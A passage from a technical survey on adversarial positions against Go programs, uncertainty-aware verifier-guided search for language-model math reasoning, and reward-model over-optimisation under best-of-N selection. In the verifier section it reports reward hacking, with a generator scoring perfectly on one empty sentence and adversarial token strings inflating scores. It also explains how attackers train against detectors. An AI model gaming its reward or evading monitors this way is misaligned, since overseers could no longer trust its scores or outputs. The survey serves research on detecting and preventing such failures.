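The values improved a lot, but in both games the divergence fell by a larger proportion than the error. Training the two judgements to agree therefore makes the program better, but may make disagreement a less reliable warning of errors, because the remaining errors come with less disagreement.

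### When a short search and a long search disagree

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions that mislead a short search but not a long one. They took positions from game records and added one or two stones that didn't affect who was winning. They compared KataGo's judgement after at most 50 visits with that of a stronger examiner, KataGo with 800 visits. They counted a value error when the two estimates of the chance of winning differed by at least 0.5, and a bad move when it lowered the examiner's estimate by at least 0.5.

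| KataGo's visits | Games with a value error | Games with a bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures come from 19 games, and a game counts as a success if even one altered position misleads the program. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the result shows that misleading positions exist near most games, but not that they are common. Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who could make its opponent play a pointless stone would have easier ways to win.

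Comparing the two searches would expose many of these mistakes. But the examiner sometimes makes the same mistake as the short search, so Lan and colleagues gave it the best move from the original position as a hint, which a program would not have in a real game.

Researchers also found that KataGo's network relies too much on the most recent move. When they averaged its policy over two orders of the same moves, attacks with one added stone succeeded against the network in 58 per cent of games instead of 84. The order of moves rarely matters in Go, so a policy that changes with it is another sign that the network is being misled.

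### KataGo's predictions in the games it lost

In games against the cyclic attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. A warning based on disagreement would have to come earlier, while the estimate was still high.

In one game described by Wang and colleagues, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved this ring of stones and won by a huge margin, so a warning more than a hundred moves after the attack began could still have come in time.

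KataGo's estimate collapses too late to warn that it is being misled. In 25 games that KataGo lost to an earlier version of the attacker, its last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 games against the final attacker, with KataGo using ten million visits.

In some games, the targeted program's estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. This happened once during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone, while the attacker's estimate changed much more slowly. Such swings would be a good reason to search longer, but the extra search helps only if the swings start while the ring of stones can still be saved.

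The pass attack gave even less warning. KataGo won only three of 250 games without search, but after its last move in each game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a 135-point win one move before losing by 86 points. The attacker's network predicted the final score to within about two points, so a similar network can judge these positions well if it trains on the right games.

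If a program's estimate collapses late in one game, that information can still be useful in the next. A program with calibrated estimates loses only one game in 100 from positions that it scores at 99 per cent. Two such losses in a row would have a one-in-10,000 chance, so after them the program should stop relying on its estimates against that opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

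### What could the program do after an alarm?

The obvious response is to search for longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. They went back to the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won and checked whether more search would find a winning move.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
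| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The attacker in these games had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The final attacker sets deeper traps, including the ones described earlier that a billion visits did not solve. An alarm that only starts a longer search would probably come too late at the program's last chance to escape, but it might work earlier in the game, when the program has more ways out.

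The program could also play safe moves when it is far ahead. In the game described above, KataGo could have given up many points to connect its stones and still won. There is some evidence that this would help. An early version of KataGo became harder to beat as the attacker adapted to later versions. Wang and colleagues think the early version didn't detect the trap but played many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. It still lost some games. If an alarm doesn't indicate which stones are in danger, the program would have to guess where to defend.

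### False alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one position in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those positions and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.9\%$$

In a million positions, the detector would find 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and give 9,999 false alarms. For half its alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

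The effect of false alarms depends on how much extra search each one triggers. If each alarm increased the search tenfold, false alarms would add about 9 per cent to the program's total search. If each increased it from 1,600 visits to 500,000, the program would need about four times as much search overall.

The program could also count alarms over a whole game. This detector would give about one false alarm in 120 moves of an ordinary game, but about 37 alarms if 40 of the 120 positions were adversarial. This assumes that the detector has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each adversarial position. But if it misses a ring once, it will probably miss the same ring on the next move too.

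### Judgements that fail together

All three measures of disagreement are likely to miss rings. KataGo's policy learns to copy the search, which relies on the value network, so a mistake in the values can spread to the policy, and the two often seem to agree in the positions that matter. If the value network misjudges a position and the leaves beneath it by the same amount, the gap between their values doesn't reveal the error. And if the search still chooses the wrong move after a billion visits, its result can look settled. The gift attack should produce more disagreement, because its consequences appear within a few moves.

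The network's inner layers may contain a better signal. Wang and colleagues compared positions that were almost identical except that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The network's activity differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26 but only slightly in the layer before. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. A detector could monitor these channels, but the researchers had to know about the weakness before they could find them, because they found them by comparing complete rings with broken ones.

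An attacker can also train against the detector. As described earlier, He and colleagues beat three image detectors at once, including one that examined the classifier's inner layers. In Go, the attacker could do this with its existing training method. An alarm that changes KataGo's moves becomes part of the opponent the attacker practises against, so the attacker learns from the games in which the alarm fails.

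The cyclic attacker has already adapted to longer searches in this way. Early in training, the victim could often save its stones until just before the capture, and even a moderate search could stop the attack. As training continued against stronger searches, the attacker learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves earlier, before KataGo's estimate showed any danger.

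## Does uncertainty help when language models search over reasoning steps?

When a language model solving a mathematics problem generates dozens of possible steps and keeps those with the highest scores, it tends to keep overrated ones, just as a game program tends to choose overrated moves. This happens even though the model has no opponent to steer it towards misjudged positions. Several groups have therefore added uncertainty estimates to this kind of search. Their methods usually improve benchmark results, mainly because the search discards fewer good solutions, whereas an exploit makes the search accept a bad one.

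### Searching over steps

One model, the generator, writes the next step of a solution, and a second model, the verifier, scores the solution so far. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a common method called step-level beam search. In one setup, the generator writes 64 possible first steps and the search keeps the eight with the highest scores. The generator then writes eight continuations of each, and the search keeps the top eight of these 64 new candidates. This repeats until the search has eight complete solutions.

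Some verifiers are outcome value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, much as a value network estimates the chance of winning a game. Others are process reward models, which estimate whether each step is correct. A step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress, so the two kinds can score it very differently.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a move that scored badly at first, whereas beam search permanently discards low-scoring candidates. If the verifier underrates all the sound candidates at a single step and beam search drops them, it fails to solve the problem.

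### Why guided search falls behind

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes several complete solutions without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points beam search with an outcome value model was ahead of repeated sampling on MATH, a set of competition problems.

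| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 |

With a process reward model, the search lost by even more at 32 solutions. The comparison also favors the search because it matches the two methods on the number of complete solutions, not on the amount of text generated. The search wrote eight candidates for every step it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text.

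Yu and colleagues then found that in 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches guided by a value model, the generator had written at least one partial solution that could still reach the right answer, but the search had dropped every such candidate.

A small calculation shows how this produces the pattern in the table. Suppose the generator solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the search has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a sound candidate at each of ten steps. If the generator always supplies a sound candidate, the search succeeds 60 per cent of the time, far more often than a single attempt. But at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds 97 per cent of the time. Keeping more candidates helps the search much less if the verifier underrates all the sound ones for the same reason.

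*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem when the program has to give one final answer. On a test of only 23 problems, several tree searches did no better than best-of-N, which writes complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score, although the searches used more computation. The paper also found that the verifier became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. In chess and Go, by contrast, deeper search reaches positions nearer the end of the game, which are usually easier to evaluate.

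### Drawing scores at random

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to stop the search from discarding sound but unfamiliar steps. Their verifier gives a range of possible scores:

$$v = x\,b + x\,(W+W_0)\,\zeta$$

x is the list of numbers that represents the partial solution inside the verifier, and xb is the ordinary score. W₀ contains random weights that never change, W contains weights that the verifier learns, and ζ is a random vector. Training adjusts W to cancel W₀, so a familiar partial solution gets nearly the same score whatever ζ is. The two cancel less completely on an unfamiliar partial solution, so its score varies more with ζ.

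This is effectively an ensemble of ten small final layers and adds very little computation. But all ten layers take the same x as input, so if x is the same for a sound step and a flawed one, each layer gives the same output for both.

The search chooses candidates by Group Thompson Sampling. It draws one ζ, scores every candidate with it and keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this with new draws until it has enough different candidates. If it keeps selecting the same ones, it fills the remaining places at random.

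Suppose candidate A scores 0.80 ± 0.01 and candidate B scores 0.70 ± 0.15. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, B beats A in about a quarter of draws. If B scored 0.70 ± 0.01 instead, it would almost never beat A.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a small generator, Mistral 7B. The table shows coverage.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
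|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the new search closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary search and repeated sampling, which had done better. With a single solution, however, it lost a third of ordinary search's advantage. When the search can keep only one candidate, choosing an uncertain one means dropping the one with the best score. As before, the new search generated far more text than repeated sampling.

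Some of the gain may come from the randomness and not from the uncertainty estimates. In their study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues gave each candidate with score v a weight of

$$e^{v/\tau}$$

and chose among the candidates at random in proportion to these weights. With τ = 10 and scores between 0 and 1, the weights differ by at most 10.5 per cent, so the choice is almost uniform. Yet on MATH it kept a sound candidate 6.1 percentage points more often than taking the eight highest scores did. On level 5 problems, after training on the easier levels, the gain was 11.2 points. The eight highest-scoring candidates may often be variations on the same mistake, whereas a random eight are more varied.

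A fair test of the uncertainty estimates would compare Group Thompson Sampling with this kind of random choice. Yu and colleagues compared it only with two fixed rankings. Ranking candidates by their mean score plus one standard deviation did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also say their method doesn't help on MATH, where the verifier is too weak, and that a score with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

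A newer method uses randomness without any estimate of the verifier's error. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, have the generator propose one step at a time and accept it with probability

$$(V\,Q)^{\alpha}$$

where V is the estimated chance that the step is correct, Q the estimated chance that the solution will succeed, and α sets how much the search relies on these estimates. With V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8, the search accepts the step 72 per cent of the time if α is 1 and 19 per cent of the time if α is 5. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes several solutions independently in this way and returns the most common answer.

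This method was more accurate on average than beam search and the other methods compared. Each solution develops separately, so one overrated step can't spread to all of them, as it can in beam search, where all the surviving candidates may descend from the same step.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, use uncertainty to decide which candidates to score again. They estimate it with dropout, one of the methods described earlier. At each step, the search works as follows:

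1. The verifier scores each candidate seven times, which gives a mean and a spread.
2. The search marks candidates with a large spread as doubtful.
3. It adds a bonus to each doubtful candidate's mean. If the result is no more than 0.04 below the best mean among the reliable candidates, the doubtful one gets extra scoring passes.
4. The generator writes continuations of each candidate in proportion to e^(mean/0.2).

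Scoring is cheap compared with writing. On their hardware, generating one step takes about as long as 18 scoring passes.

The threshold for a doubtful candidate is 0.003. The paper's formula applies this threshold to the standard deviation, but in the paper's example, the threshold separates reliable from unreliable steps only if it is applied to the variance.

In that example, the verifier gives a flawed step a mean score of 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, and a correct step 0.76 with a variance of 0.001. The variances show which score is unreliable, but running the verifier more times only makes the mean more precise. If the mean stays at 0.85, the flawed step gets 61 per cent of the continuations that the two steps share. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would put the correct step ahead, by 0.73 to 0.67, while adding one would increase the flawed step's lead.

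The fixed rules spend the same effort on easy and hard steps, so Song and colleagues also trained a small controller to adjust them. It receives statistics on the scores and their spread, the depth of the search and the remaining budget. It uses these to set the threshold, the margin, the two budgets and how strongly each budget concentrates on the best candidates. They first trained it to imitate the fixed rules, then by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a small penalty for computation.

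Song and colleagues tested 15 generator-verifier pairs on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and on AIME24, a harder set of 30 competition problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over the pairs and budgets of 4 to 256 candidate solutions.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA, the strongest earlier method | 68.8% | 13.6% |
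| Uncertainty-aware, fixed rules | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text reports 73.73 per cent for the controller on MATH-500, but the 15 results in its table average 72.39. The controller beat every other method in all 15 pairings on both benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck, although the pairings share the same problems. On AIME24, its lead over DORA is about one problem out of 30.

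In three of the pairings, removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed rules lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 to 6.8 points. But the version without them also scored each candidate only once, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of knowing which scores are doubtful from the benefit of averaging several scores. Giving every candidate the same number of extra scoring passes would separate the two.

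### What the theorem proves

Song and colleagues support their method with two propositions. The first concerns a search that trusts a single score. At each of T steps, it meets unfamiliar candidates with probability ε. When it does, it chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss is then at least

$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,\Delta$$

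which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

In the second proposition, the search averages K scores for each candidate at step t, adds a bonus and picks the highest total. If K grows at least in proportion to t, the loss grows no faster than

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$$

Song and colleagues conclude that taking account of uncertainty slows the build-up of errors. But the bonus depends only on t and K, which are the same for every candidate at a step, so it can't change which one comes first:

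$$\arg\max_h\left(\bar R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{K}}\right)=\arg\max_h \bar R(h)$$

where R̄(h) is the average score of candidate h. A search with no bonus would make the same choices and have the same guarantee. The improvement comes entirely from averaging more scores.

Averaging helps in the proof because Song and colleagues assume unbiased scores, which average to the truth over all plausible versions of the verifier. Suppose instead that every version overrates a certain kind of flawed step by 0.20, and that the correct alternative's true score is only 0.10 higher. More passes then make the search more likely to choose the flawed step. If the probability of meeting such a step stays constant, the loss is again proportional to T.

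The guarantee is also weak for solutions of ordinary length. With ten steps, ε = 0.2 and t passes at step t, the main term of the bound on the drop in the chance of success is 2.8, although the drop can't exceed 1. With a hundred times as many passes, that term falls to 0.28.

The bonus does matter in Song and colleagues' search, because only doubtful candidates get it. With seven passes at the fifth step, it adds 0.20, so a doubtful candidate can be up to 0.24 behind the best reliable one and still get more passes. But a slightly doubtful candidate gets the same bonus as a very doubtful one.

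### False rejections and false acceptances

Group Thompson Sampling and Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search both give candidates with uncertain scores another chance. This corrects false rejections, where the search drops a sound step because the verifier underrates it. It can also add false acceptances, because some of those candidates may be flawed.

False acceptances do little harm if a proof checker or a set of software tests examines every finished solution, because a flawed candidate takes up a place in the search but can't become the final answer. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which also penalizes false acceptances only for the places they take up. If the verifier itself picks the final answer, it may pick a flawed solution that remained in the search.

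The search could favour uncertain candidates while exploring and subtract the uncertainty only when it chooses the answer, as in a game program. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested this combination. It would still miss mistakes whose estimated uncertainty is low.

### Averaging verifiers and saving effort

Another option is to average the scores of separate verifiers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found that correct solutions to the same problem often got very different scores, partly because they were worded differently, so the search kept switching between lines of reasoning and left many unfinished. Averaging two verifiers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, about 16 more problems out of 1,319. On 500 MATH problems, the gain was between 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search.

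As with value networks, averaging the verifiers' scores does not remove the errors that the verifiers share. The search also uses only the average, so it treats scores of 0.70 and 0.70 the same as scores of 0.95 and 0.45.

"Uncertainty" can also refer to the generator's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the proposed next steps differ in meaning. When the steps are nearly the same, the search keeps only the two with the highest scores and generates two continuations of each instead of four. With Qwen3-32B as the generator and MCTS as the search method, this cut the text generated per MATH-500 problem by 90 per cent, while accuracy went from 88 to 89 per cent.

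This saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't protect against verifier errors. If the generator proposes the same mistake four times, the search treats the step as settled and uses less computation on it. Some of the other tests are also dated. Qwen3-32B solved 98 per cent of GSM8K problems with ordinary beam search, whereas the generator that Yu and colleagues used solved 53 per cent in one attempt. Gains with weak generators may not carry over to strong ones.

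### Verifiers under attack

All of these searches were tested on ordinary benchmark problems. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, instead tried to fool the verifiers by searching for a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against a small verifier, Skywork-1.5B, the string raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used to find it. The same method barely changed a larger Skywork verifier's scores and failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, though each test used only eight solutions.

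Tiwari and colleagues then trained a generator to earn high scores, and it learned to exploit both verifiers they tested. With Skywork-1.5B, it wrote elaborate but wrong solutions that scored above 0.8, while its accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. With the Qwen verifier, it scored 1.0 by writing only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step for the verifier to penalise. The exploit depends on the verifier, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining verifiers with different weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

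In one of their experiments, rewording the solutions written for Skywork-1.5B, without changing the mathematics, lowered the solutions' average score from 0.64 to 0.47. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork verifier's scores by only 0.02 on average. A large drop after rewording might therefore be a sign that a generator is exploiting the verifier's bias toward certain styles, at least until the generator is also trained to pass that check.

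In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train the verifier against an attacker. The attacker is a generator that alters correct steps and earns a reward when the verifier accepts the resulting error. The verifier learns from these errors, including ones from earlier versions of the generator so that it doesn't forget them. Unlike an uncertainty estimate, this training can correct mistakes that the verifier was confident about.

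Juneja and colleagues report that solvers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate with the new verifier than with the best earlier one, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike the training data. The 3.4-point average may be too high, because for one solver they list an average of 72.6 per cent for the earlier verifier but 80.2 per cent for another method that did worse on four of the five benchmarks. They measured accuracy on benchmark problems, so their results don't show whether the trained verifier is harder for a new attacker to fool.

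## Do reward model ensembles and cautious selection prevent over-optimisation?

Best-of-N is the simplest way to search with a language model. It draws N complete answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This is a search tree one step deep, with N leaves and the maximum as its backup. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score estimates how highly people would rate an answer.

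Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting a very good one, but also the chance of getting a bad one with a very high score. Over-optimisation begins when the second effect cancels or outweighs the first, so that true quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising.

### How quality rises and then falls

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the top 1 per cent of its scores go to worthless answers. Let u be an answer's rank among everything the generator might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Say that true quality equals u below 0.99 and is 0 above it. The winner among N answers has rank u with density Nu^(N−1), so its average true quality is

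$$\int_0^{0.99}u\,N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.99^{\,N+1}$$

| N | Optimisation pressure | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 26% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With a hundred answers to choose from, the program does worse than if it had picked one at random. Yet this reward model ranks 98 per cent of random pairs correctly, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

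The second column measures how far selection moves the program away from the generator's usual answers. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which for best-of-N comes to

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Once N is large, multiplying the number of answers by ten adds about 2.3. If the generator can write the same answer twice, the formula gives an upper limit.

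Most later work starts from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judges. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The program then selected answers with a proxy, and the gold model measured their true quality. If d is the square root of the optimisation pressure, the gold score followed

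$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, for example, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same pressure.

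### Which errors make quality fall

True quality can keep rising under stronger selection even when the score is imperfect. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, answers with higher scores are always better on average. The top-scoring answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but it is still better on average than the runner-up. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of its apparent advantage is real on average. Since the gold score did fall in their experiments, the proxies must have made errors of another kind.

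*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens with other kinds of independent error when true quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off below the limit. With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the generator's average, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a great answer. Even normal errors can push the winner's quality below that of a random answer if the reward model is least reliable on bad answers, since most of the extreme scores then go to bad answers.

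Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the fall its current name, inference-time reward hacking, and describe four patterns: quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. They state a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as N grows, whatever the true reward, but this is too general. If the top 0.01 per cent of scores in the example above went to perfect answers, average quality would be 0.81 with 10 answers, 0.06 with 500 and 0.63 with 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds, in which quality changes direction no more often as N grows than it does as one moves up the reward model's ranking. Stopping at the first fall is therefore the best choice only when quality has a single peak along that ranking.

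Khalaf and colleagues propose to stop increasing N when true quality peaks, or to select less greedily. Soft best-of-N selects an answer at random with weights e^(λ × score), the same kind of choice that some searches make over reasoning steps. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Their method HedgeTune finds the N or λ at which true quality stops rising, and in their tests this avoided the later fall in quality. But HedgeTune needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known, and the value it finds applies to the generator, reward model and kind of prompt in that sample.

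Softer selection helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations of safety constraints under every type of scoring error.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble might expose a bad answer with a high score, because other reward models may score it lower. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of one answer:

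$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
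| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because one of B's scores is very high, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. All three rules choose C, whether it is excellent or all five models overrate it.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too cautious for another. The minimum can mislead because reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. If one model's scores are shifted down by three points relative to the others', the minimum may always be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by training each model to keep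 the sum of its scores for each pair of answers close to zero.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. In half the experiments, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between human judges. The program chose from up to 12,500 answers, a pressure of about 8.4.

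With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The mean over-optimised when labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not over-optimise with either kind of label.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, because the generator itself trains to earn high scores and can learn to write answers that it would almost never have written before. The cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original generator prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

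### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

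On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the accuracy of the largest ones varied with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The models disagreed much more about the answers that one of them had selected. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model rated those answers more highly than models with different pretraining did, so they seem to have shared more of its errors.

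The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the unselected generator, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, separate fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the reward models separately more than doubled the gain. These win rates may be somewhat too high, because the model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data. But a language model without that training also judged the ensembles' choices to be better. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

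Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what generators learned to write when trained against the ensembles. About half the answers from a generator trained to be helpful were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes. The ensembles with separate pretraining didn't prevent any of this, because all their members gave these habits high scores.

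These failures come from reinforcement learning, so they don't show that best-of-N would fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 answers per prompt, a pressure of only 3.2, while Coste and colleagues reached 8.4, so neither result rules out the other. The two studies also used different sources of truth, and a gold model's preferences may be easier for smaller reward models to learn than people's are.

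*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble's average score is optimised, adding members removes their separate errors but not a bias they share. Averaging value networks has the same limit.

### Inference-time pessimism

A program can also be cautious with just one reward model, by limiting how strongly it selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's mean squared error ε² on the generator's own answers. Suppose selection makes an answer w times as likely as the generator does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers is then at most

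$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[w]\;\varepsilon^2}$$

For best-of-N, w is at most N, so the loss is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.2 for a hundred answers. For 2,500 answers it is 1, which is the largest possible loss, so the limit no longer rules anything out. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-N does lose about this much.

A small N has its own cost, because the program may never draw a good answer. How large N needs to be depends on the generator's coverage, C, which is the average value of w for the ideal way of answering. If the generator is right 5 per cent of the time, and the ideal is to give only its correct answers in the same proportions, then C is 20. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

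$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

Because N controls both terms, even the best N can leave a shortfall that shrinks only as ε^(2/3).

The replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting for caution, β. It works as follows:

1. The program draws N answers and scores them.
2. It gives an answer with score r the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), and sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or an extra answer if it rejects them all.

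If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and β = 0.2, then λ is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The top answer gets 62.5 per cent of the total weight, whereas best-of-N would always choose it. With β = 0.05, the top answer gets all the weight.

The important difference appears when N is large. If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer can have a weight above 1/β + 1, which is 11 when β is 0.1. Suppose the generator writes a worthless answer with a perfect score once in a million attempts. Best-of-N with ten million draws would almost certainly return it. The pessimistic method would return it at most about 11 times in a million, however many answers it drew. This cap is like the budget of the limited adversary described earlier, except that here the program limits how far its own search can multiply a probability.

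The same cap applies to a brilliant answer that the generator writes once in a million attempts. The guarantee therefore depends on coverage. Again leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

for every sufficiently large N. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can guarantee much better. With C = 20 and ε = 0.02, this comes to 0.09 times a constant. In practice nobody knows C or ε exactly, so the developer has to tune β.

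The guarantee is strong only if good answers are reasonably common and the reward model's average error, ε, is small. It protects against large errors on rare answers. But if the reward model overrates long answers and a third of all answers are long, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning also depends on coverage, but it required error limits that held for each action. This guarantee needs only a limit on the average error, measured over answers from the generator that the program uses.

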